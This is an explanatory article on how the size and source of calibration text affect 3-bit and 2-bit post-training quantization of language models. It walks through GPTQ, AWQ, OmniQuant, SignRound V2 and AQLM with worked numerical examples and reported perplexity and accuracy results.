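# How the size and representativeness of calibration data affect 3-bit and 2-bit quantization of large language models

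## Compressing model weights with the help of sample text

Post-training quantization shrinks an already trained language model by storing each weight in a few bits instead of the usual 16. Most methods use a small sample of text, called the calibration set, to determine how to round the weights. Rounding does little harm at 8 bits, and usually at 4. At 3 bits the errors are large enough to need careful handling, and at 2 bits they can make the model unusable.

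A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most of this computation happens in linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers x, one for each input channel, and multiplies it by a table of numbers W to give its output, Wx. The entries of W, called weights, are fixed after training, while the entries of x, called activations, change with every token. Each number in the output is a sum of activations, each multiplied by one weight, so an error in a weight changes the output in proportion to the activation it multiplies. Sample text can therefore help in deciding how to round the weights, because it shows how large the activations tend to be.

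### Why people compress the weights

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *AWQ* that these fill 350 GB at two bytes each, while a B200, a data-centre processor from Nvidia, has 192 GB of memory. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) compressed OPT-175B, an openly available model of the same size. At 16 bits per weight, it needed five processors with 80 GB each. At 3 bits, it took about 63 GB, plus 9 GB of working memory for a text of 2,048 tokens, so it ran on one of these processors, but at 4 bits it would have been too large for one.

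Smaller weights also make the model generate text faster, because the processor has to fetch the weights from memory for each token. Lin and colleagues calculated that an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, can perform about 165 operations for each byte it fetches, but generating text for a single user requires only about one, so the card spends most of its time waiting for data. Frantar and colleagues generated each token about 3.25 times as fast with 3-bit weights on one processor as with 16-bit weights spread over five.

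In this setting, weights account for far more memory traffic than activations. Many methods therefore compress only the weights and leave the activations at 16 bits, abbreviated as W3A16 or W2A16. Training a model with low-bit weights from the start, or retraining it at length, generally preserves more accuracy but takes far more computation. Training a model with 175 billion weights takes tens to hundreds of processor-years, whereas Frantar and colleagues quantized one in about four processor-hours.

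### The grid and its rounding error

With b bits a computer can tell 2^b values apart: 16 values at 4 bits, 8 at 3 bits and only 4 at 2 bits. The commonest scheme spaces them evenly. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, define such a uniform grid by its bit width, a scale and a zero point. The scale s is the distance between neighbouring grid values. The zero point z is the integer code that stands for a weight of exactly zero. Each weight w becomes an integer code q, and when the model runs, software turns the code back into an approximate weight ŵ:

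q = clip(round(w / s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1)

ŵ = s (q − z)

Clipping keeps the code between 0 and 2^b − 1, so a weight beyond either end of the grid is set to the grid value at that end. Round-to-nearest (RTN) uses only these two formulas. It moves each weight to the closest grid value and needs no data.

The simplest scale, s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1), stretches the grid over the whole range of a group of weights. If the weights run from −1.5 to 1.5, four bits divide that range of 3 into 15 steps, three bits into 7 and two bits into 3.

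| Bits | Grid values | Step | Expected squared error | A weight of 0.95 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.0033 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.43 | 0.0153 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.0833 | 0.50 |

In the last column, the grid runs from exactly −1.5 to 1.5, which in this case requires a fractional zero point. Some implementations allow fractional zero points. Rounding the zero point to an integer shifts the grid by up to half a step.

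Rounding to the nearest of a set of values spaced s apart leaves an error between −s/2 and s/2. If every error in that interval is equally likely, the average squared error is s²/12. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) uses this as a "high-resolution approximation", and *Dissecting Quantization Error* (2026) writes the same quantity as the squared range divided by 12(2^b − 1)², where b is the number of bits. The range cancels when comparing bit widths, so going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the expected squared error by (15/7)², or about 4.6, and going from 3 to 2 multiplies it by about 5.4, for a total factor of 25.

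At 2 bits this formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the steps are small compared with the spread of the weights. Suppose most weights in the group are close to zero and a few large ones set its range. On the grid −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, a weight near zero is off by almost 0.5, so its squared error is nearly 0.25, about three times what the formula predicts. With an integer zero point, the grid could instead be −2, −1, 0, 1. The small weights would then have small errors, but they would all round to zero, which removes the differences between them.

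One can also narrow the grid. If it covers only −1.2 to 1.2, the 2-bit step shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8 and the expected squared rounding error falls by 36 percent, but a weight of 1.5 is clipped to 1.2. Nagel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between rounding error and clipping error. Whether narrowing the grid helps depends on how much the few large weights affect the output, which cannot be determined from the weights alone.

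### Group size

A large weight also increases the rounding error of the weights quantized with it. If a single weight in the example grew from 1.5 to 3.0, the range would grow to 4.5 and the 2-bit step to 1.5, and the expected squared error of every weight in the group would be 2.25 times as large. Most methods limit this effect by dividing each row of W into groups of neighbouring weights and giving each group its own scale and zero point. The number of weights in a group, often 128, is called the group size.

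Smaller groups take more storage because each group has its own scale and zero point. With a 16-bit scale and a 2-bit zero point, Frantar and colleagues put the true size of a 2-bit model at about 2.2 bits per weight for groups of 128 and about 2.6 for groups of 32. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of 128 at every bit width. *Robust Ultra Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization via Stable Diagonal Curvature Estimate* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of 128 at 4 bits, 64 at 3 bits and 32 at 2 bits, and keeps both the scale and the zero point in 16 bits. That adds 32 bits to every 32 weights, so its 2-bit models take 3 bits per weight. Results from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model and nominal bit width.

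### The calibration set

RTN rounds each weight separately to the closest grid value. But the same rounding error changes the layer's output much more when the weight multiplies large activations than when its activations stay near zero. To find out how large the activations are, one has to run text through the model and record them.

Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, describe calibration data as a small set of unlabelled examples, meaning text without questions or correct answers, used to generate layer activations. The usual set has 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 tokens in total, roughly the length of two novels. Frantar et al. took theirs from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Zhao et al. and Kim et al. mostly used Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2, and Lin et al. used the Pile, a collection ranging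 from medical abstracts to company e-mails.

Researchers normally draw the sequences at random, without further selection. Williams and Aletras attribute this to a general belief that compression methods are robust to the exact choice of text, and to earlier findings that adding more examples brings diminishing gains.

### Reconstruction loss and the matrix H

GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, both try to keep each layer's output on the calibration text close to what it was before rounding. The measure of closeness is the reconstruction loss. Write E = Ŵ − W for the table of weight errors. For one input x, the output of the quantized layer differs from the original output by Ex. Squaring the entries of Ex, adding them up and averaging over all the calibration tokens gives

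L = average of ‖Ex‖² = tr(E H Eᵀ), where H = average of x xᵀ.

Here ᵀ turns rows into columns, and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. *QuIP* (Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) writes the loss in this form and calls H a proxy Hessian. The GPTQ literature calls it the Hessian because, apart from a constant factor, H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights in one row. A more literal name is the second-moment matrix. The calibration text affects the loss only through H, so if two samples produce the same H for a layer, any given rounding of that layer has the same loss on both.

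Each diagonal entry of H is the average squared activation in one input channel. The larger it is, the more an error in the weights that multiply that channel changes the layer's output. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of the activations in two channels. It is large and positive when the two activations tend to be large together with the same sign, negative when their signs tend to be opposite, and close to zero when positive and negative products roughly cancel.

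A layer with two inputs and one output shows why the off-diagonal entries matter. Let both diagonal entries be 1 and the off-diagonal entry 0.9, so the two inputs nearly always move together. If rounding raises both weights by 0.4, the loss is 0.16 + 0.16 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.16, or 0.608. If rounding raises one weight by 0.4 and lowers the other by 0.4, the last term changes sign and the loss is 0.032. The individual errors are the same size in both cases, but in the second they almost cancel in the output, so the loss is 19 times smaller.

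With RTN, such cancellations happen only by chance. Chee and colleagues show that when weights are spread evenly between grid values, rounding to the nearest integer gives an average loss of (m/12) tr(H), where m is the number of rows in W. For a grid with step s, the loss is s² times as large. The formula includes only the diagonal of H because the products of unrelated errors average to zero. A method that coordinates its rounding across channels can do better by using the off-diagonal entries, but a layer with 4,096 inputs has about 8.4 million distinct off-diagonal entries to estimate, compared with 4,096 diagonal ones.

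The coarse grid also makes the choice of calibration text matter. As Zhao and colleagues observe, the original weights have zero reconstruction loss on any input, so they would be the best choice for every calibration set if the grid contained them. A grid with four values per group almost never does, so every available rounding introduces errors. The calibration text determines, through H, which of those errors add little to the measured loss.

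### Perplexity and task accuracy

Reconstruction loss measures one layer at a time. The usual measure for the whole model is perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss on a text, and lower values are better. The loss for a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The average loss is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen evenly among four candidates each time. If quantization cut the third probability from 1/8 to 1/128 and left the others unchanged, the perplexity would double to 8.

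On WikiText-2, OPT-175B has a perplexity of 8.34 at 16 bits. Frantar and colleagues measured 9.58 for their 2-bit version with groups of 128 weights, and 8.94 with groups of 32.

Researchers also test compressed models on ordinary questions. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures perplexity on WikiText-2 and C4 and accuracy on tests including PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage), WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to), ARC (school science), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Most of these tests are multiple-choice, so a model that has lost all its abilities still scores well above zero, and a quantized model has collapsed if its average accuracy is close to that of guessing. On the eight tests that Kim and colleagues average,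 guessing would score about 35 percent, while the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scores 67.8 percent.

The text in these evaluations may or may not resemble the calibration set. Kim and colleagues, for example, calibrate on the training portion of WikiText-2 and measure perplexity on its test portion, so both sets of text come from Wikipedia. Users may apply the model to Korean correspondence or Python code. The methods choose weights that keep the reconstruction loss low on a few hundred thousand tokens from one source. What happens to the model when that sample is too small, or unlike the text the model later processes?

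## How GPTQ, AWQ and iterative methods use the calibration text

How much harm a small or unusual calibration set can do depends on what a method measures on the text and how many rounding decisions follow from those measurements. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (Jiang, Chen and Tian, 2026) divides the common methods by whether they make repeated gradient updates. GPTQ and AWQ make none, so the paper calls them single-pass methods. The iterative methods, OmniQuant, SignRound V2 and AQLM, improve their settings over hundreds or thousands of small steps.

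### GPTQ

GPTQ goes through the model one Transformer block at a time. A Transformer block is the repeating unit of a language model, and in OPT each block contains six linear layers. Within a layer, one column of W holds all the weights that multiply one input channel. Frantar and colleagues process each layer as follows:

1. Run the calibration text through the block, compute x xᵀ for every token that reaches the layer, and add up the results to get H. (Using the sum instead of the average makes no difference, because a common factor cancels in step 5.)
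2. Add a small constant λ to every diagonal entry of H, so that the computer can invert the matrix stably. This is called damping, and λ is usually 1 percent of the average diagonal entry.
3. Invert H and factorize the inverse into a triangular matrix and its transpose (a Cholesky factorization). The triangular matrix contains all the coefficients that step 5 needs.
4. Take the next column and round each weight in it to the nearest grid value.
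5. Shift the weights in the columns that still have full precision, to compensate for the error from step 4.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no columns are left.

When GPTQ rounds a weight w_j to ŵ_j, step 5 changes every remaining weight w_k in the same row to

w_k − (w_j − ŵ_j) · [H_F⁻¹]_kj / [H_F⁻¹]_jj

Here H_F is the part of H for column j and the columns after it. The fraction depends on how the input channels vary together. If channels j and k tend to be large together with the same sign, and no other channels are involved, the fraction is negative, so GPTQ lowers w_k when it raises w_j.

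*Provable Post-Training Quantization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same step as a least-squares fit. After each rounding, GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to bring the layer's output on the calibration text as close as possible to the original output. The fit lets those weights take any value, although GPTQ will later round them too.

GPTQ is a faster version of Optimal Brain Quantization, which went through each row separately and always rounded the weight that would add the least error. Frantar and colleagues found that in large layers any fixed order works nearly as well. If every row uses the same order, all the rows can share one inverse, because H depends only on the inputs. For a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this cuts the work by a factor of about 4,096. GPTQ uses the factorization in step 3 because updating the inverse after every column lets numerical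 errors build up. In models with more than a few billion weights, those errors almost certainly ruined at least a few layers by shifting the remaining weights in the wrong directions.

The inputs in step 1 come from a partly quantized model. After quantizing a block, Frantar and colleagues run the calibration text through it and use the outputs as inputs to the next block. They report that this noticeably improves results with almost no extra computation. However, GPTQ compares a layer's original and quantized weights on the same altered inputs, so it does not correct for errors from earlier blocks. Qronos, a later method that Zhang and colleagues also analyse, is designed to reduce those errors by matching the original layer's output on the original inputs as closely as possible.

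### A two-weight example

The layer with two inputs and one output from the discussion of H shows the benefit and risk of step 5. Both diagonal entries of H are 1, and the off-diagonal entry is 0.9. If rounding raises the first weight by 0.4, the loss without any correction is 0.4², or 0.16.

The inverse of H has 5.26 on its diagonal and −4.74 off it, so the fraction in the update formula is −0.9. GPTQ therefore lowers the second weight by 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Leaving aside the second weight's own rounding, the loss is now

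0.4² + 0.36² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.16 + 0.13 − 0.26 = 0.03

The correction removes four fifths of the loss. When GPTQ then rounds the second weight, the loss grows by exactly e², where e is the rounding error relative to the weight's shifted value.

Suppose that in later text the two inputs are as large as before but uncorrelated, so the off-diagonal entry is zero. The last term disappears and the loss is 0.16 + 0.13 = 0.29, which is higher than it would have been without the correction. If the inputs tended to have opposite signs, with an off-diagonal entry of −0.9, the loss would be 0.55.

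The correction can help even if the later text doesn't match the calibration text exactly. If the off-diagonal entry for the later text is ρ, the loss with the correction is 0.29 − 0.288ρ, which is below the uncorrected loss of 0.16 when ρ is greater than 0.45. In this two-weight case, the correction reduces the loss if more than half of the measured correlation persists.

Damping makes the correction smaller. Zhang and colleagues show that adding λ to the diagonal of H has the same effect as adding one artificial input per channel to the calibration data, with the value √λ in that channel and zero in all the others. Because each of these inputs activates only one channel, they weaken the correlations that GPTQ finds. They also add λ times the sum of the squared weight errors to the reconstruction loss that GPTQ minimizes. With very large damping, H is close to a multiple of the identity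 matrix, the correction vanishes and GPTQ becomes round-to-nearest.

| λ in the example | Shift of the second weight | Loss on calibration text | Loss if the inputs become uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the usual 1 percent) | 0.356 | 0.030 | 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.063 | 0.192 |
| Very large | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The usual setting, which Frantar and colleagues chose for numerical stability, barely changes the shift in this example, so it gives almost no protection against a change in the text.

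The correction lowers the measured loss but also moves the weights further from their original values, raising the sum of the squared weight errors from 0.16 to 0.29. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this "weight drift" and proposes adding a penalty on it to the reconstruction loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is the term that damping already adds to GPTQ's objective, so for GPTQ it amounts to choosing a larger λ. The full method also penalizes some weights more than others.

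### What the link to Babai's algorithm adds

*The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that GPTQ is the same as an algorithm László Babai published in 1986, except that it goes through the columns in the opposite order. Babai's algorithm looks for the point in a lattice, a regular array of points, closest to a given target. In quantization, the target is the output of one row of original weights on the calibration text, and the lattice points are the outputs the row could produce if its weights were rounded to a grid with no upper or lower limit. The lattice points lie on parallel planes. The algorithm moves the target to the nearest plane, then repeats the search within that plane until it reaches a single point. Moving the target to the nearest plane is the same operation as GPTQ's shift of the remaining weights.

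One consequence is a limit on the loss. For one row of weights, Chen and colleagues show that it cannot exceed

¼ · (s₁²d₁ + s₂²d₂ + … )

where s_j is the grid step for column j, and d_j is the part of that channel's average squared activation that cannot be predicted from the channels still to come. In the two-weight example d₁ is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and d₂ is 1, so with a step of 1 the loss is at most 0.30. Round-to-nearest could reach 0.95, if both errors were half a step in the same direction.

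The formula also explains why many implementations quantize the channels with the largest average squared activation first and those with the smallest last. The last columns have few or no columns after them to absorb their errors. Chen and colleagues devised a more careful ordering, but it improved accuracy only modestly.

This limit applies to the calibration text, because each d_j comes from H. It also assumes that no weight is clipped, which is harder to satisfy at low bit widths. If a 2-bit grid covers the whole range of a group of weights, every weight starts within 1.5 steps of one end of the grid, whereas at 4 bits a weight can start as far as 7.5 steps from the nearest end. As GPTQ adds up corrections from many columns, it can push a weight past the end of the grid, and clipping then causes an error larger than half a step. When weights are quantized in groups, Frantar and colleagues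 can set each group's scale from weights that already include the earlier corrections, which makes clipping less likely, but shifts within the group can still cause it. In one variant, Chen and colleagues avoid clipping by storing the weights that overflow the grid separately, at higher precision.

### AWQ

AWQ rescales the weights before rounding them and leaves the rounding rule unchanged. Lin and colleagues based it on an experiment with OPT-6.7B, quantized to 3 bits in groups of 128 weights. Round-to-nearest raised the model's perplexity on WikiText-2 from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1 percent of the input channels at 16 bits lowered it to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest activations, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights. With random channels it was 24.23. A few channels therefore account for most of the increase in perplexity, and they can be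 identified from the activations.

Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit weights in one layer is awkward for the hardware, so Lin and colleagues protect the important channels while quantizing them to 3 bits like the rest. They multiply the weights of such a channel by a factor s greater than 1, round them, and divide the channel's activations by s. The two changes would cancel if the weights weren't rounded. Rounding error in the scaled weight is about as large as before, but dividing the activations by s makes its effect on the output about s times smaller.

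On a grid of whole numbers, a weight of 0.3 rounds to 0, an error of 0.3. If the weight is first doubled to 0.6, it rounds to 1. Halving the activation to compensate makes that 1 count as 0.5, so the error is 0.2. Doubling the weights in a channel in effect halves its grid step, which lowers its largest possible rounding error from 0.5 to 0.25.

Scaling up a weight may increase the error in the other weights in its group, because if it becomes the largest, it widens the quantization step for all of them. Lin and colleagues tested this on OPT-6.7B by scaling 1 percent of the channels. A factor of 2 lowered perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92, but a factor of 4 gave 12.36, because the step had changed in 21 percent of cases and the remaining channels had larger errors.

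AWQ therefore gives each channel its own factor and uses the calibration text to decide how strongly to scale:

1. For each input channel, compute the average size of the activations, ignoring their signs.
2. Raise these averages to a power α between 0 and 1, and use the results as scaling factors. A channel with an average of 16 gets a factor of 1 when α is 0, 4 when α is 0.5, and 16 when α is 1.
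3. Scale the weights, round them, undo the scaling, and measure how far the layer's output on the calibration text is from the original output.
4. Try 20 values of α and keep the one with the smallest output error.
5. Narrow the range of the grid where clipping the largest weights reduces the squared error.

At run time, the division by s usually costs nothing, because software can build it into the operation that precedes the layer.

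In the two-weight example, if both channels have the same average activation size, AWQ gives the same result as round-to-nearest, apart from any clipping. Both channels get the same factor, and scaling every weight in a group equally stretches the grid by the same amount, so the rounding doesn't change. AWQ therefore doesn't produce the cancellation that GPTQ does, but it also avoids the loss of 0.29 when the correlation disappears.

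AWQ's scaling factors use only the average activation size of each channel, which is why Lin and colleagues say that the method relies very little on the calibration set. The search in steps 3 and 4 uses more of the sample, because it compares output errors that depend on every entry of H, including the correlations between channels. But the search chooses only one number from 20 candidates, so it can do little to fit individual weights to peculiarities of the sample. The clipping step adds more choices, though these only set the ends of the grid.

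AWQ and GPTQ can also work together, since AWQ changes the weights before rounding and GPTQ changes how they are rounded. For OPT-2.7B at 2 bits with groups of 64, Lin and colleagues measured a perplexity of 28.15 with GPTQ alone and 25.70 with both.

### OmniQuant, SignRound V2 and AQLM

The iterative methods repeatedly make small adjustments to all their settings, using gradients to reduce a loss. In OmniQuant, SignRound V2 and the last stage of AQLM, this loss measures the difference between the output of a whole quantized Transformer block and that of the original block.

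A block contains several linear layers, an attention step that combines information from different tokens, and other non-linear functions. Fitting the whole block lets an error in one layer offset an error in another. H then no longer summarizes the text, because the non-linear parts respond to individual activations. Two samples with the same H in every layer can therefore produce different block losses.

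A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. OmniQuant and SignRound V2 therefore use an approximate gradient that ignores the rounding. Lin and colleagues had considered approximate gradients for choosing AWQ's scales, but found that the results did not converge reliably.

**OmniQuant** learns where the grid should end. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OmniQuant*, keep the original weights fixed and introduce two clipping strengths, γ and β, each between 0 and 1. The step becomes

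s = (γ · max − β · min) / (2^b − 1)

When both strengths are 1, the grid covers the full range of the weights, and smaller strengths narrow it. The method then rounds each weight to the nearest value on the new grid. It can also learn to scale and shift the input channels, much as AWQ scales them. For LLaMA-family models with 16-bit activations, Shao and colleagues found that the scaling and shifting made a negligible difference and left it out.

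OmniQuant uses the usual 128 sequences from WikiText-2 and updates its quantization settings after each one. It makes 20 passes through the set for most configurations and 40 at 2 bits, where each block therefore receives 5,120 updates based on the same 128 sequences.

**SignRound V2** learns how to round each weight. The original SignRound gives each weight its own offset v, initially zero, and adds it before rounding, so the code becomes round(w/s + v). For example, a weight 0.4 steps above zero would normally round to 0, but an offset of 0.15 moves it to 0.55, which rounds to 1.

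*SignRoundV2* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches for good scales before any learning. For a 2-bit grid, it tries 181 candidate scales and picks the one with the smallest squared weight errors, after multiplying each error by the average activation of its channel. As in AWQ, this uses one average per channel and ignores correlations between channels. The method then learns the offsets, and a correction to each scale, in 200 steps. It uses only the sign of the gradient, so an offset moves up or down by at most 0.005 at each step. Each step processes eight sequences, so with the default 128 sequences the method uses each one about 12 times. It leaves out the largest 0.1 percent of the squared errors in each batch to keep a few extreme outputs from dominating.

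The same paper describes an optional use of calibration text for models that mix bit widths. The method estimates how much quantizing each layer would hurt the model, using only 16 sequences of 256 tokens (4,096 tokens in total), then gives more bits to the sensitive layers.

Jiang and colleagues tested the initial scale search without the learning that follows it. They quantized six models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights to 2 bits, in groups of 128, using general text for calibration. Average accuracy over ten tasks was 31.4 percent with round-to-nearest, 38.6 percent with the scale search alone and 53.6 percent with the full SignRound V2 method, compared with 64.3 percent for the original models. Most of the improvement over round-to-nearest therefore came after the search. They caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition, because the full method also has settings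 that the search lacks.

**AQLM**, introduced in *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2024), uses learned lists called codebooks instead of an evenly spaced grid. It divides each row into short groups of weights and replaces each group with an entry from one codebook or a sum of entries from several. In one 2-bit version, a codebook has 65,536 entries of eight weights each, so identifying an entry takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight. An ordinary 2-bit grid allows the same number of combinations for eight weights (4⁸), but their positions follow a fixed pattern, whereas AQLM learns the positions.

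The codebooks also take up memory. With codebooks of this size, Llama-2-7B needs 2.29 bits per weight, while Llama-2-70B needs 2.07 because its larger layers spread that memory over more weights.

AQLM uses the text in three stages:

1. It begins with codebooks made by clustering the original weights, then looks for the combination of entries that gives the lowest reconstruction loss.
2. It holds those choices fixed and adjusts the numbers in the codebooks by gradient descent, 100 steps at a time. It alternates between this stage and the search until the loss stops improving.
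3. After finishing all the layers in a block, it adjusts the codebooks, the scales and the few unquantized parameters together, to bring the block's output closer to the original.

The first two stages use the calibration text only to compute H, as GPTQ does. The third runs the same text through the block and compares the outputs directly. Egiazarian and colleagues found that adjusting the codebooks in this stage mattered far more than adjusting the other parameters. They also tested a stage that tunes the entire model to reproduce the original's next-token probabilities, which helped most at 2 bits.

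### How much each method takes from the text

The table compares the methods on a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has 16.8 million weights. In this comparison, the grid-based methods use groups of 128 weights, and AQLM uses the codebook with 65,536 entries.

| Method | What it measures on the text | What it sets with the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 8.4 million distinct entries of H | The shifts that precede the rounding of 16.8 million weights |
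| AWQ | 4,096 average activation sizes, and the output error for 20 exponents | One exponent, and the clipping limits |
| OmniQuant | Block output errors | 262,144 clipping strengths |
| SignRound V2 | 4,096 average activations, and block output errors | 16.8 million rounding offsets and 131,072 scales |
| AQLM | 8.4 million distinct entries of H, and block output errors | 2.1 million codebook choices and 524,288 codebook numbers |

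These counts alone do not determine the risk of overfitting, which means fitting the sample closely in a way that does not carry over to other text. SignRound V2 has 64 times as many offsets as OmniQuant has clipping strengths, but it starts from ordinary rounding and makes only 200 small steps. OmniQuant makes far more updates, but each of its settings can only narrow the grid for a whole group of weights. GPTQ has no settings to learn, but it uses every entry of H, including those estimated badly from the sample. With fewer than 4,096 tokens, H has no inverse without damping.

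If later text produces large activations in channels that had small ones during calibration, AWQ will have protected the wrong channels. The errors in those channels are then about as large as with round-to-nearest, or somewhat larger where the scaling has widened a group's range. Unlike GPTQ, AWQ doesn't adjust some weights to cancel errors in others, so it has no cancellations that a change in activation correlations could undo.

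The iterative methods can depend on such cancellations without computing a correlation. In the two-weight example, rounding the second weight down after the first has rounded up reduces the output error, so SignRound V2's updates would push the second offset that way. The result would resemble GPTQ's, and its error would also grow if the two inputs stopped moving together. More calibration text gives a better estimate of which inputs move together, and Egiazarian and colleagues found that AQLM kept improving, by smaller and smaller amounts, up to 4,096 sequences. But more text from the same source cannot show how these correlations change in other kinds of text.

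## How badly 3-bit and 2-bit models fail, and how much calibration explains

A poor calibration set is only one of several reasons a low-bit model can fail, so judging its effect requires knowing how models perform with an ordinary set. Zhao and colleagues provide this baseline for Meta's Llama 3 models, using the usual 128 calibration sequences, taken from WikiText-2, and groups of 128 weights. They also measured perplexity on WikiText-2, so the calibration text resembled the test text about as closely as it could.

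### Perplexity at 4, 3 and 2 bits

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Unquantized | Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.16 | GPTQ | 14.27 | 18.65 | 1,720 |
| | | AWQ | 14.55 | 21.12 | 108,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.22 | GPTQ | 7.48 | 8.60 | 98.67 |
| | | AWQ | 7.55 | 9.01 | 1,630,000 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.78 | GPTQ | 4.17 | 5.41 | 13.92 |
| | | AWQ | 4.18 | 5.38 | 1,420,000 |

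Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The 8B model quantized to 2 bits with AWQ has a perplexity of 1.6 million, which is worse than uniform guessing.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so the loss shows more clearly how the damage grows. With GPTQ, the loss of the 8B model rises by 0.035 at 4 bits, 0.175 at 3 bits and 2.61 at 2 bits. The increase at 3 bits is 4.9 times the increase at 4 bits, close to the factor of 4.6 by which the expected squared rounding error grows. The increase at 2 bits is 15 times the increase at 3 bits, while the formula for the rounding error gives a factor of only 5.4. With AWQ, the loss increase grows by a factor of 5.0 from 4 to 3 bits and 56 from 3 to 2 bits. The formula is least reliable at 2 bits, but the jump in loss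 is so large that rounding errors in individual weights probably don't account for all of it.

GPTQ works better on larger models, but AWQ at 2 bits does not. With GPTQ, the 70B model's loss rises by 0.36 at 3 bits and by 1.30 at 2 bits, 3.6 times as much, with no sudden jump. The 2-bit model still scores only 48.2 percent on seven multiple-choice tests, compared with 80.6 percent before quantization and about 36 percent for guessing. The unquantized 1B model scores 58.7 percent, has slightly lower perplexity, and takes up about 2.5 GB, compared with roughly 20 GB for the 2-bit 70B model.

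At 3 bits, every model in the table still works. GPTQ lowers accuracy by 8.2 points for the 1B model, 5.9 for the 8B and 2.0 for the 70B, while AWQ lowers it by 6.0, 4.5 and 1.6. One 3-bit result may reflect the choice of calibration text. On Llama-3.2-3B, the two methods have similar perplexities on WikiText-2 (15.74 for GPTQ and 15.19 for AWQ), but on C4, which neither used for calibration, GPTQ's is 30.34 and AWQ's is 20.80. This would be expected if GPTQ had fitted its corrections to WikiText-2. However, the C4 gap is much smaller for the 8B model (15.39 for GPTQ and 14.43 for AWQ).

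### Group size and other differences in setup

Kim and colleagues quantized the same 8B model to 2 bits in groups of 32 weights, again with 128 sequences from WikiText-2. GPTQ's perplexity was 28.33, compared with 98.67 in Zhao and colleagues' study, and AWQ's was 128, compared with 1.6 million. Round-to-nearest still gave about 42,000. The two studies used different implementations and stored the zero points differently, so group size may not explain the whole improvement.

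AWQ should benefit particularly from small groups, because scaling up an important channel can stretch the grid for every weight in its group. Kim and colleagues plotted one randomly chosen group from Llama-2-7B and found that AWQ had stretched the grid so far that most of the other weights landed on a few grid values. A 2-bit grid has only four values, so this leaves few to distinguish those weights. If 1 percent of channels are important and randomly positioned, about 72 percent of groups of 128 contain at least one, compared with 28 percent of groups of 32.

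Smaller groups help, but they add considerably to storage. The "2-bit" models of Kim and colleagues take 3 bits per weight once scales and zero points are included. A 3-bit model with groups of 128 takes about 3.15 bits per weight, and GPTQ's perplexity in that format was 8.60. GPTQ's 2-bit model, with a perplexity of 28, performed close to chance, averaging 35.7 percent on eight tests where guessing scores about 35 percent.

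The outcome also depends on the model. In the same study, 2-bit versions of Qwen3-14B kept some of their ability, scoring 51.8 percent with GPTQ and 53.7 percent with AWQ, compared with 69.4 percent before quantization. Mixtral-8x7B, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, scored 56.4 percent with AWQ but 37.5 percent with GPTQ, which is still close to guessing.

*AWP* (Liu, Koike-Akino et al., 2025) reports very different numbers for Llama-3.1-8B with groups of 128. With calibration on the Pile, WikiText-2 perplexity at 2 bits was about 2,000 for GPTQ and 30,000 for AWQ. GPTQ's perplexity is about 20 times higher than in the table above, and AWQ's is about 50 times lower. The calibration text differs, but other differences in setup probably contribute, because GPTQ's perplexity is already unusually high at 4 bits (9.95), where calibration text usually matters little.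 The paper's own method, also called AWP, reduces the reconstruction loss in repeated steps. It had the lowest perplexity of the three at 4 and 3 bits but the highest at 2 bits, about a million. Once a model has failed this badly, its exact perplexity is of little use for comparing methods.

### Which configurations collapse

Accuracy more clearly separates working models from failed ones. Jiang and colleagues, whose 2-bit results for SignRound V2 appear above, also tested the other methods and bit widths on the same six models and ten tasks, again calibrating on general text. They call a model collapsed if its average accuracy is 0.35 or lower. This cutoff is a convention, but it is sensible because guessing would score roughly 0.30 on these tasks.

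| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Collapsed at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 0.627 | 0.550 | 0.314 | 5 of 6 |
| SignRound V2, scale search only | 0.631 | 0.594 | 0.386 | 1 of 6 |
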